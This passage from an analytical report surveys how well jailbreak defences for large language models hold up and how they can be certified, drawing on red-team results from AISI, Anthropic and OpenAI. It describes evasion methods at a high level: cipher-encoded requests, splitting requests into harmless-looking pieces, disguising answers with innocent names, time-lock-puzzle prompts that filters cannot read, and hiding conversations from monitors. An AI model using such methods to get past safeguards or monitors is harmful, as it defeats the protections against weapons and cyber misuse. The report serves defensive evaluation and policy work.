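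Hiding parts of the text gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. In a simplified example, a prompt has 100 tokens, and a filter labels many copies of it, each showing only ten tokens chosen at random. The majority label wins. If the attacker has altered three tokens, about 73% of copies contain none of them, so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the votes. If more than 77% of copies of the original prompt would be labeled "harmful", most copies of the altered prompt must still get that label. The system can estimate that share only by sampling copies, which adds computation. The last column of the table gives the number of copies that must all agree for 97.5% confidence in the result.

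| Tokens altered, out of 100 | Votes the attacker can influence | Share of "harmful" votes needed | Copies that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 8 |
| 3 | 27% | 77% | 15 |
| 6 | 48% | 98% | 164 |
| 7 | 53% | over 100% | no guarantee possible |

Showing fewer tokens would extend the guarantee to more alterations, but a filter can't reliably classify a request from five of its words. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, train the model to handle text with parts missing. On Llama 3, their method reduced the success rate of attacks that use the model's gradients from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a measured rate for one family of attacks, not a proven limit, and the proof covers only prompts that differ from the original in a limited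 number of places.

### Why rewording escapes the guarantees

An attacker who rewrites a request as a scene in a novel may keep hardly any of its original tokens, so guarantees for six altered tokens or 20 added ones don't apply to the result. Erasing words from the scene doesn't recover the plain request either, because the scene doesn't contain it.

To certify a system against rewording, a developer would first have to define the set of all texts that ask for the same thing. Tokens are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable way to define when two texts mean the same thing. A filter that could reliably recognise a harmful request in any wording would make most of the methods described above unnecessary.

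Pratap and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary, fluent language from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models, with and without five defences that process the prompt. The defences include self-denoised smoothing, which hides some words and has the model fill them in; semantic smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's responses to paraphrased copies of the prompt; and perplexity filtering, which looks for statistically unusual text. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without an added defence, so most of the successful attacks were on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

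| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filtering | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Pratap and colleagues believe that some defences made models less safe, and suggest that SmoothLLM's random characters weakened Phi-4's refusals. That is possible, but the data are noisy. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it can't make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek-R1's compliance rose from 0% to 11% with it. The increase must come from random variation in the answers, from the judge or from the set-up, and the same could be true of other differences in the table. The safer conclusion is that none of the five defences came close to protecting the two weaker models.

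The results for erase-and-check fit the theory well. Its success rate was 13.16% whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the filter always gave all shortened versions of a prompt the same label. The theorem still holds, but its condition isn't met. The test was also easy for the defences because nobody had adapted the prompts to get past them.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation and raises an alarm when suspicion builds up. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations that spread a harmful goal over four turns. The attack succeeded in 42% of them, and the monitor raised no alarm in 88% of those successful attacks. The monitor's stopping rule is provably close to the best possible, but only if harmful turns look more suspicious than harmless ones, and in this test they did not. The attack succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 in 76% of the conversations,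 although the model had refused all 100 single prompts.

Some systems get a guarantee from their design rather than from testing. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of prompt-injection defences in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, hidden instructions would arrive too late to change the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. These designs suit only some tasks, and they don't carry over to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user giving the instructions. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

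### Proofs that some safeguards must fail

Other researchers have tried to prove that a general guarantee is impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, in which training has made the bad part's weight small but not zero. Each sentence in a prompt shifts weight towards the part more likely to have produced that sentence.

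Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the good part. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, since 2^20 is roughly a million. After 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If the initial weight were halved, the attacker would need only one more sentence. In this model, any behaviour that training leaves possible can be made likely by a long enough prompt.

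The argument holds only if the model behaves like such a mixture, suitable sentences remain available, and the prompt can be as long as the attacker needs. It covers only the model, so a separate classifier might still stop the exchange.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address filters. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sealing a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. The construction works as follows:

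1. The attacker seals a harmful instruction in a puzzle, which takes little work.
2. The attacker encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a prompt that otherwise looks innocent.
3. The model extracts the puzzle, spends the time needed to solve it, and follows the instruction.
4. The filter, which runs much faster than the model, can't solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

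The proof assumes that such puzzles exist (as cryptographers generally believe), that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model and no access to its internals. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one slower than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for filters that rewrite prompts and for filters that check the model's answers. The version for answers applies only where harm is hard to recognise, since, as they point out, answers are easy to filter when harm is obvious.

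They prove that there are models no such filter can protect. They don't show that any model on the market is one of them, and they concede that the model in their proof may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and give the example of a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. An inspector can't use a result of this kind to determine whether a particular system is secure. The result also doesn't cover safeguards that read a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probes, though this doesn't prove that those safeguards work.

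No general method can certify every model from the outside, so a treaty could not rely on one. A narrower guarantee, covering one model or one kind of attack, is still possible.

### Making attacks expensive enough

A defender can reply that a breakable safeguard still works if breaking it takes more skill, time or money than a would-be attacker has. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, although they set out to learn whether defences could be broken, not how hard it was to break them. They also note that cryptography is secure in the same way, but with an enormous margin. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day has a far smaller margin.

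The data show that some defences increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one contest scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. An attacker would therefore need about 28 times as many submissions. That is a substantial improvement if the developer closes accounts after a few failures, but otherwise it would only slightly hinder an attacker. In the automated search, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. The median excludes cases where the search never succeeded, so the true increase is larger. The contest's entire prize fund was $500 for each of its 40 challenges, though most participants were unpaid.

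As with success rates, testing can bound the time an attack requires in only one direction. If a team breaks a system in 50 hours, the fastest attack takes at most 50 hours of such a team's work. The defender needs to show that any successful attack would take at least a certain amount of time, and a team that gives up after 1,000 hours hasn't shown that, because another team might have succeeded in ten.

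The rule of three can limit the share of attackers who would succeed if testers sample attackers instead of prompts. Suppose that 20 independent teams, drawn at random from everyone with a certain level of skill, each spend 100 hours on a system, and all fail. With 95% confidence, at most 14% of such teams would succeed in that time. This limit accounts for adaptation because the teams choose their own attacks. Lowering it to 1% would require about 300 teams, all of which fail.

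Even 1% might not be low enough. If 300 teams each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If that team publishes its method, everyone else can copy it for almost nothing until the developer fixes the problem. Evidence about cost would therefore have to include how quickly methods spread and developers respond. It would also need regular updating, because the automated attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study used language models to write their prompts, and better models will probably make this cheaper.

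The sample of attackers has to resemble those the treaty is meant to stop. Testers can recruit students, hobbyists and professional security researchers, but they can't draw a random sample of foreign intelligence services. A limit obtained this way would therefore apply only to less capable attackers.

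## How well do the leading models hold up?

No published test establishes an upper limit on what attackers can do to a leading model. The results show only what particular testers managed with the access and time they had. They suggest that experts need hours to break the best-guarded systems, compared with minutes for earlier ones, but only on the topics that developers guard most heavily. By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken every system it had tested, and it has broken at least two more since.

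Some testers report successes per attempt, others hours of work, and others the number of jailbreaks they found, and these units can't be converted into one another. The table draws on Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both 2026), and the news site The Decoder's coverage of AISI's test of GPT-5.5. A system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a new model.

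| System | Tester | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Anthropic | The company's own tests | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Bounty participants | Open challenge to break the system | One universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | Red-teamers for Anthropic | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
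| Two unnamed systems released six months apart, 2024–2025 | AISI | Expert red-teamer | Universal jailbreak for biology in 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Expert red-teamers, six hours | Universal jailbreak for cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI | Inside information on the safeguards, often a few hours | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round |
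| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Fixed prompts, model without its classifiers | 1.7% to 8.5% succeeded, depending on the topic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | Feedback from the safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

These figures do not apply to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, because each figure describes one version of a model with one set of safeguards.

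### Two generations of classifiers

According to Anthropic, its first Constitutional Classifiers system used two classifiers. One checked what the user sent, and the other checked the model's answer as the model produced it. The company trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

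In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

At a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme for finding a universal jailbreak, and participants found one.

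Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names. The disguises worked because the output classifier checked the answer without the question, and an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the instruction that defined the code.

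Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it needed 50% more computing power. The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, saves most of that computing power by running its lightweight probe first. Anthropic says the system uses a fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needs alone. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

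Red-teamers then spent 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic reports as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 4.4%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded in a set that usually beat the unguarded model. The newer figure is the number of distinct vulnerabilities divided by all the queries the testers sent, including their failed experiments. An attacker who learned of that one vulnerability might be able to use it repeatedly.

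The 198,000 attempts were not all independent trials. They average 116 per hour of testing, or one every 31 seconds. At that rate, many were probably automated or small variations on one another. The 1,700 hours are a better guide to how hard people tried.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on Anthropic's definition. The testers had eight target questions, and Anthropic counted an attack as universal only if it drew answers to all eight in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got full answers to only seven would not count. This strict definition makes sense if an attacker needs every step of a long procedure, but it also makes it easier for a company to report that no universal jailbreaks were found.

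Some of the jailbreaks that worked also made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science on which guessing would score 25%, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks. Others did less damage, and Anthropic considers this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

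### Measuring security in hours

AISI has worked with most of the leading developers, attacking their systems to test them. In its December 2025 report, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It says these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and that the answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

If every system fails, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. AISI therefore records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert broke the earlier system's biology safeguards in 10 minutes using a public attack. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far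 longer than its expert did.

This measure has advantages over a success rate. The testers choose their method and adapt it to the defence, as a real attacker would, and the result is a rough estimate of the effort an attack takes, which a defender can compare with the effort an attacker could make. But Davies, whose team does the testing, calls it a "pretty rough metric" and says they are working on better ones.

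One weakness is sample size. Each time appears to come from a single search, and search times vary with luck. Suppose that an expert working on a system has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute, whatever has gone before. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

1/(1 + *r*).

With *r* = 42 (seven hours divided by ten minutes), this probability is 2.3%. If we also count cases where the first search takes at least 42 times as long, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. On the same assumption, the 95% range for the true ratio of difficulty runs from just over 1 to more than 1,600. The later system is probably harder to break, since the known attack that broke the earlier one was not enough to break it, but the figure of 40 is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

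The time it takes to jailbreak a system also depends on what the testers already know. They can try an attack they already have almost immediately, though inventing it may have taken someone weeks. Two equally skilled teams could therefore report very different times for the same system. The figures would be more reliable if several teams attacked each system separately and the results included the times of teams that gave up.

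The testers' access matters at least as much. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave testers at AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off some safeguards so that the testers could test others separately. A criminal with an ordinary account has none of this and would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. But thousands of people can attack a released model for months, and only one has to succeed.

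Finally, the time needed to break a model depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the comparison of the two systems, timing stopped when an attack achieved a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for it. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, all of which OpenAI had supplied. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns, as it would in a real attack. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI did not verify the final fix.

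OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, more heavily than any of its earlier models. Automated programs searched for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI processor.

OpenAI tested the strongest jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. The model attempted the tasks over hundreds of steps, rather than giving single answers for a judge to rate as harmful or not. An attack succeeded on a task only if the model got past all the safeguards and completed the work.

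| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak left the model's ability almost intact, unlike the attacks that had sharply lowered Claude's science scores. The safeguards still stopped most of the work before the fixes. The final figure of zero applies only to this attack, because OpenAI had access to it while designing the fixes.

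AISI attacked the system in several rounds, with OpenAI improving the safeguards between them, and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. It often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

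These repeated rounds are stronger evidence than the time taken by a single search, because an expert might break one version quickly by luck. Breaking every version, after each set of repairs, suggests that many jailbreaks remained to be found. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of prompts

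OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports how often each model tested refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI tested the models without their classifiers, so the results describe only the models' own refusals. The table below shows the share of prompts that got through, calculated by subtracting each refusal rate from 100%.

| Topic | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
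|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 26.2% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 23.0% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 41.0% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

Much of the gap between the biology figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model of July, and those for Astra in September comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It had other AI models write prompts to beat its earlier models, so high rates for Sol were to be expected. The figures therefore don't show that Sol would answer nearly every dangerous biology question, or that the problem had almost disappeared by September. Prompts written to beat Astra would produce a higher rate for Astra, though the table can't show how much higher.

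Part of the improvement is probably real. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's style. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation. In that test, a model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

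The same model can produce very few violations on ordinary traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last reply. It estimated that about 0.0086% of replies would break its harassment policy and 0.07% would break its policy on sexual content. These rates reflect typical users, who are rarely trying to jailbreak the model, while the 94.2% comes from prompts selected for their strength. A regulator's impression of the model could therefore depend heavily on which figure they saw.

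SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also tested Astra with its safeguards in place. It used one set of requests that it thought a model should refuse and another that it thought harmless.

| System | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Astra let through half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted blocked and refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Its 17.1% is much higher than the 1.8% and 2.7% in OpenAI's biology tests, although SecureBio tested the guarded system and OpenAI tested the bare model. The two organisations used different requests and may have had different standards for what a model should refuse. In its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers a model doesn't refuse to give can vary greatly in risk.

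Four private organisations also searched for jailbreaks in the guarded version of Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws), and the company says it put mitigations in place. The four organisations' result therefore doesn't show that the model had no jailbreaks.

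The two system cards can't be used to compare how well GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra resist AISI's jailbreaks, because the Astra card's account of jailbreak testing includes no test by AISI. The institute tested Astra and its successor in December, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. That test measured what the models can do in an attack on a company network, not how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

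### What "no universal jailbreak" leaves open

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI all report on universal jailbreaks, but they set different conditions for one.

| Organisation | How widely the attack must work | How good the answers must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Constitutional Classifiers++ | All eight target questions | About as detailed as an undefended model's |
| AISI | A range of malicious requests | Nearly as accurate as a similar model's without safeguards |
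| OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 | Several prohibited requests, without redesign | Forbidden under a detailed rubric, then checked on longer tasks |

An attack that gets accurate answers to six of Anthropic's eight questions would fall just short of Anthropic's standard for a universal jailbreak, but could well meet AISI's. Anthropic's report of zero universal jailbreaks and AISI's report of finding them in "every system" can therefore both be true, even if the safeguards are similar. The two may also have tested at different times, since AISI made its statement a month before Constitutional Classifiers++ was published.

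A count of universal jailbreaks can leave out important findings, as the case of Claude Fable 5 shows. The United States suspended access to the model within days of its launch over what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak. If that description is right, testers could have truthfully reported finding no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, despite the finding that alarmed the government. Anthropic also published a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. A jailbreak that obtains help with a harm they aren't designed to prevent is not evidence of how well they work.

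### Why some topics and companies are better protected

For a single model, Davies' team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Across recent models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The gap between topics explains the familiar pattern of users posting embarrassing outputs the day after a company publishes impressive results. The users are often attacking topics that the company guarded less heavily.

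Companies choose where to focus their safeguards, and a classifier trained to recognise requests about pathogens won't catch a request about fraud. AISI found gaps even in protected areas, including malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The share they missed was almost four times as large in cybersecurity, where AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks.

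Topics also differ in how much legitimate work resembles misuse. A security professional and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and show that it can be exploited. AISI suggests that topics with fewer harmless uses are easier to defend, because a developer can block them broadly without annoying many customers.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, despite the field's many harmless uses, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It illustrates the difficulty of separating harmless uses from misuse with live vaccines, which are made by growing the pathogen they protect against. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reduced by about 85% the number of biology conversations that the system handed to a weaker model.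 Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. But a bypass rate measured at launch applies to a system that blocked nearly the whole subject, and an attacker in September faced a different system under the same model name.

More capable models are not automatically harder to break. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may sometimes even be easier to attack, because if it understands a language or code that its monitor doesn't, an attacker can use that language to hide the conversation from the monitor. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to the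 work companies put into building and testing their defences.

Counts of jailbreaks also show differences between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. These totals need careful interpretation because ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a single underlying weakness could be counted dozens of times, and one repair might remove all of those jailbreaks. The difference between the two models that had so many and the two that did not is more informative than the totals.

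The public record is also incomplete in a way that favours the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that cover even flaws the company has since fixed. A model may therefore have no published jailbreaks because its testers can't publish them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

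### Open-weight models

All of these results apply only to attackers who have to go through the developer's system. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't have to, and AISI notes that basic techniques can remove the model's refusals cheaply.

A bypass rate based on prompts is therefore a very limited measure of an open-weight model's robustness. Four open-weight models refused all 100 of Pratap and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, which is useful to a company that runs one of them behind its own interface. But the result doesn't hold for a copy whose refusals someone has trained away. The same limitation applies when governments test open-weight models with prompts, as the United States did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

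Time-to-jailbreak figures show only part of the difference between open-weight and closed models. The summary published with Davies' talk says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise, so a jailbreak that takes five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open-weight one. AISI adds that the times for open-weight models are similar to those for less well-defended closed models, and to those for better-defended closed models on poorly guarded topics. But the developer of a closed model can strengthen weak defences by adding a classifier, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone use one.

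For open-weight models, tamper resistance is more relevant. It is how much retraining a model withstands before it gives dangerous help, and researchers usually measure it in training steps. O'Brien and colleagues raised it from a few hundred steps to as many as 10,000 by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

Someone with better data or more patience could still go further. The number of steps is also only an indirect measure of effort, because steps vary in how much data they use and take more computation on larger models. The filtered models were far smaller than the largest open-weight ones. AISI considers filtering promising but says it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge, or how well this works in practice.

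Open-weight models also limit how long a good result on a closed model stays relevant. In December 2025, AISI estimated from outside data that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that a company guards well today will be available without safeguards within a year, unless the developers of open-weight models find a way to leave it out. AISI sees strong safeguards on closed models as valuable because this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer," gives governments and others time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available.

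## How much harm does a given bypass rate allow?

The tests of leading models measure how hard it is to get a forbidden answer. Whether that answer leads to harm depends on who receives it, how good it is, what else the attacker has to get right, and whether the same help is available elsewhere. Two systems with the same bypass rate can therefore pose very different risks.

### From a rate to a number of attacks

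In this example, an attacker pursues a harmful project with several steps and may need the model's help at each one. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year who can do everything else the project requires | *N* | 100 |
| Attempts at each step before the developer closes the account | *A* | 50 |
| Chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards | *p* | 1% |
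| Chance that the answer is good enough to use | *q* | 90% |
| Steps that must all succeed | *n* | 8 |
| Chance of completing a step without the model | *b* | 50% |

Assume that the attacker opens a new account for each step and acts on the first answer that gets through, because a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The chance of getting an answer at any one step is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*A* = 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

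The attacker can complete the step alone or, failing that, with a good answer from the model. The chance of one or the other is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.395 × *q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.395 × 0.9 = 67.8%.

An attacker completes all eight steps with probability 0.678^8, or about 4.5%. Without the model, the probability is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. The 100 attackers therefore carry out about 4.5 attacks a year with the model and 0.4 without it, an uplift of about 4.1 attacks a year. Multiplying the uplift by the damage from one attack gives the expected added harm per year.

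The next table shows what happens when one input changes by a factor of two and the others stay the same.

| Change | Attacks the model adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Half as many attackers | 2.0 |
| Half as many attempts before a ban | 1.3 |
| Half the bypass rate | 1.3 |
| Half as many usable answers | 1.1 |
| Half the chance of completing a step alone | 0.5 |
| Twice as many steps | 0.2 |

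The number of steps has the largest effect, because each further step multiplies the overall chance of success by the chance of success at one step. At a 1% bypass rate, the model adds about 15 attacks a year if the project has four steps and 0.2 if it has sixteen. Other starting values could change how the inputs rank by effect.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker must find a new jailbreak for each step. Suppose instead that the same 39.5% of attackers find a universal jailbreak, which works for every step, and the rest find nothing. The model then adds 26 attacks a year instead of 4.1. If one attacker publishes the jailbreak and all 100 use it, the model adds 66. A tester who recorded only that 1% of new attempts succeed could not tell which of these situations applied.

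### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

The answer's quality, *q*, matters at every step of a long project, so even a modest loss of quality could protect against such projects. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to lower the quality of answers. But an attacker can choose a different jailbreak for each request. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, the best single jailbreak of the 37 they tested averaged 0.72 to 0.74 on three models. Picking the best one for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99.

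Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without having to judge whether weapon instructions were any good. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. In most of the tests they did this with an instruction or with extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded harmless arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own refusals. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as

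(baseline accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / baseline accuracy.

Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as lost accuracy. The tax, which is the share of accuracy lost, varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 94% of school mathematics questions correctly. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave about 8% correct. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Across attacks, the success rate didn't reliably predict the tax, so a tester has to measure both.

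These models are old, and newer ones lose less of their capability when jailbroken. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%.

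Those losses compound when a project needs several correct answers. If it needs eight and errors are independent, a 33.1% loss per answer leaves 4% of the original chance of success, while a 7.7% loss leaves 53%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from using a larger model, probably because the two studies used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study hide the request in a cipher, and a more capable model is better at decoding ciphers. Several of the attacks in the older study rewrite the request, and even a more capable model can't recover information that the rewriting has removed.

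The tax is still large on some tasks, which the average doesn't show. Opus 4.6 lost no accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols, but its accuracy on planning DNA cloning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy generally fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Even so, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker cares about how much ability remains, and a strong model can lose a lot and still be more useful than last year's model.

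The attack that matters most for safeguards, an automated method from AISI called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, probably because it leaves the question itself unchanged. On the three models that Anthropic guards with its classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest classifier. In January, Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak for its newest classifier system, though the two tests may not have covered the same version. The newer test counted only whether the classifier blocked an exchange, so it didn't measure the effect of account bans or later reviews of suspicious use.

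The evidence on longer tasks is less settled. Zhu and colleagues had an unrestricted version of Opus 4.6 work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, a result they call preliminary. The five cipher jailbreaks required the agent to work in cipher throughout, but it lapsed into plain language in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its turns, where a monitor could have caught it. Jailbreaks don't always reduce a model's ability much on long tasks, though. The one in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol left the model's hacking ability almost intact.

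For 2026 models, the jailbreak tax is real for some attacks and tasks but too unreliable to count as a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

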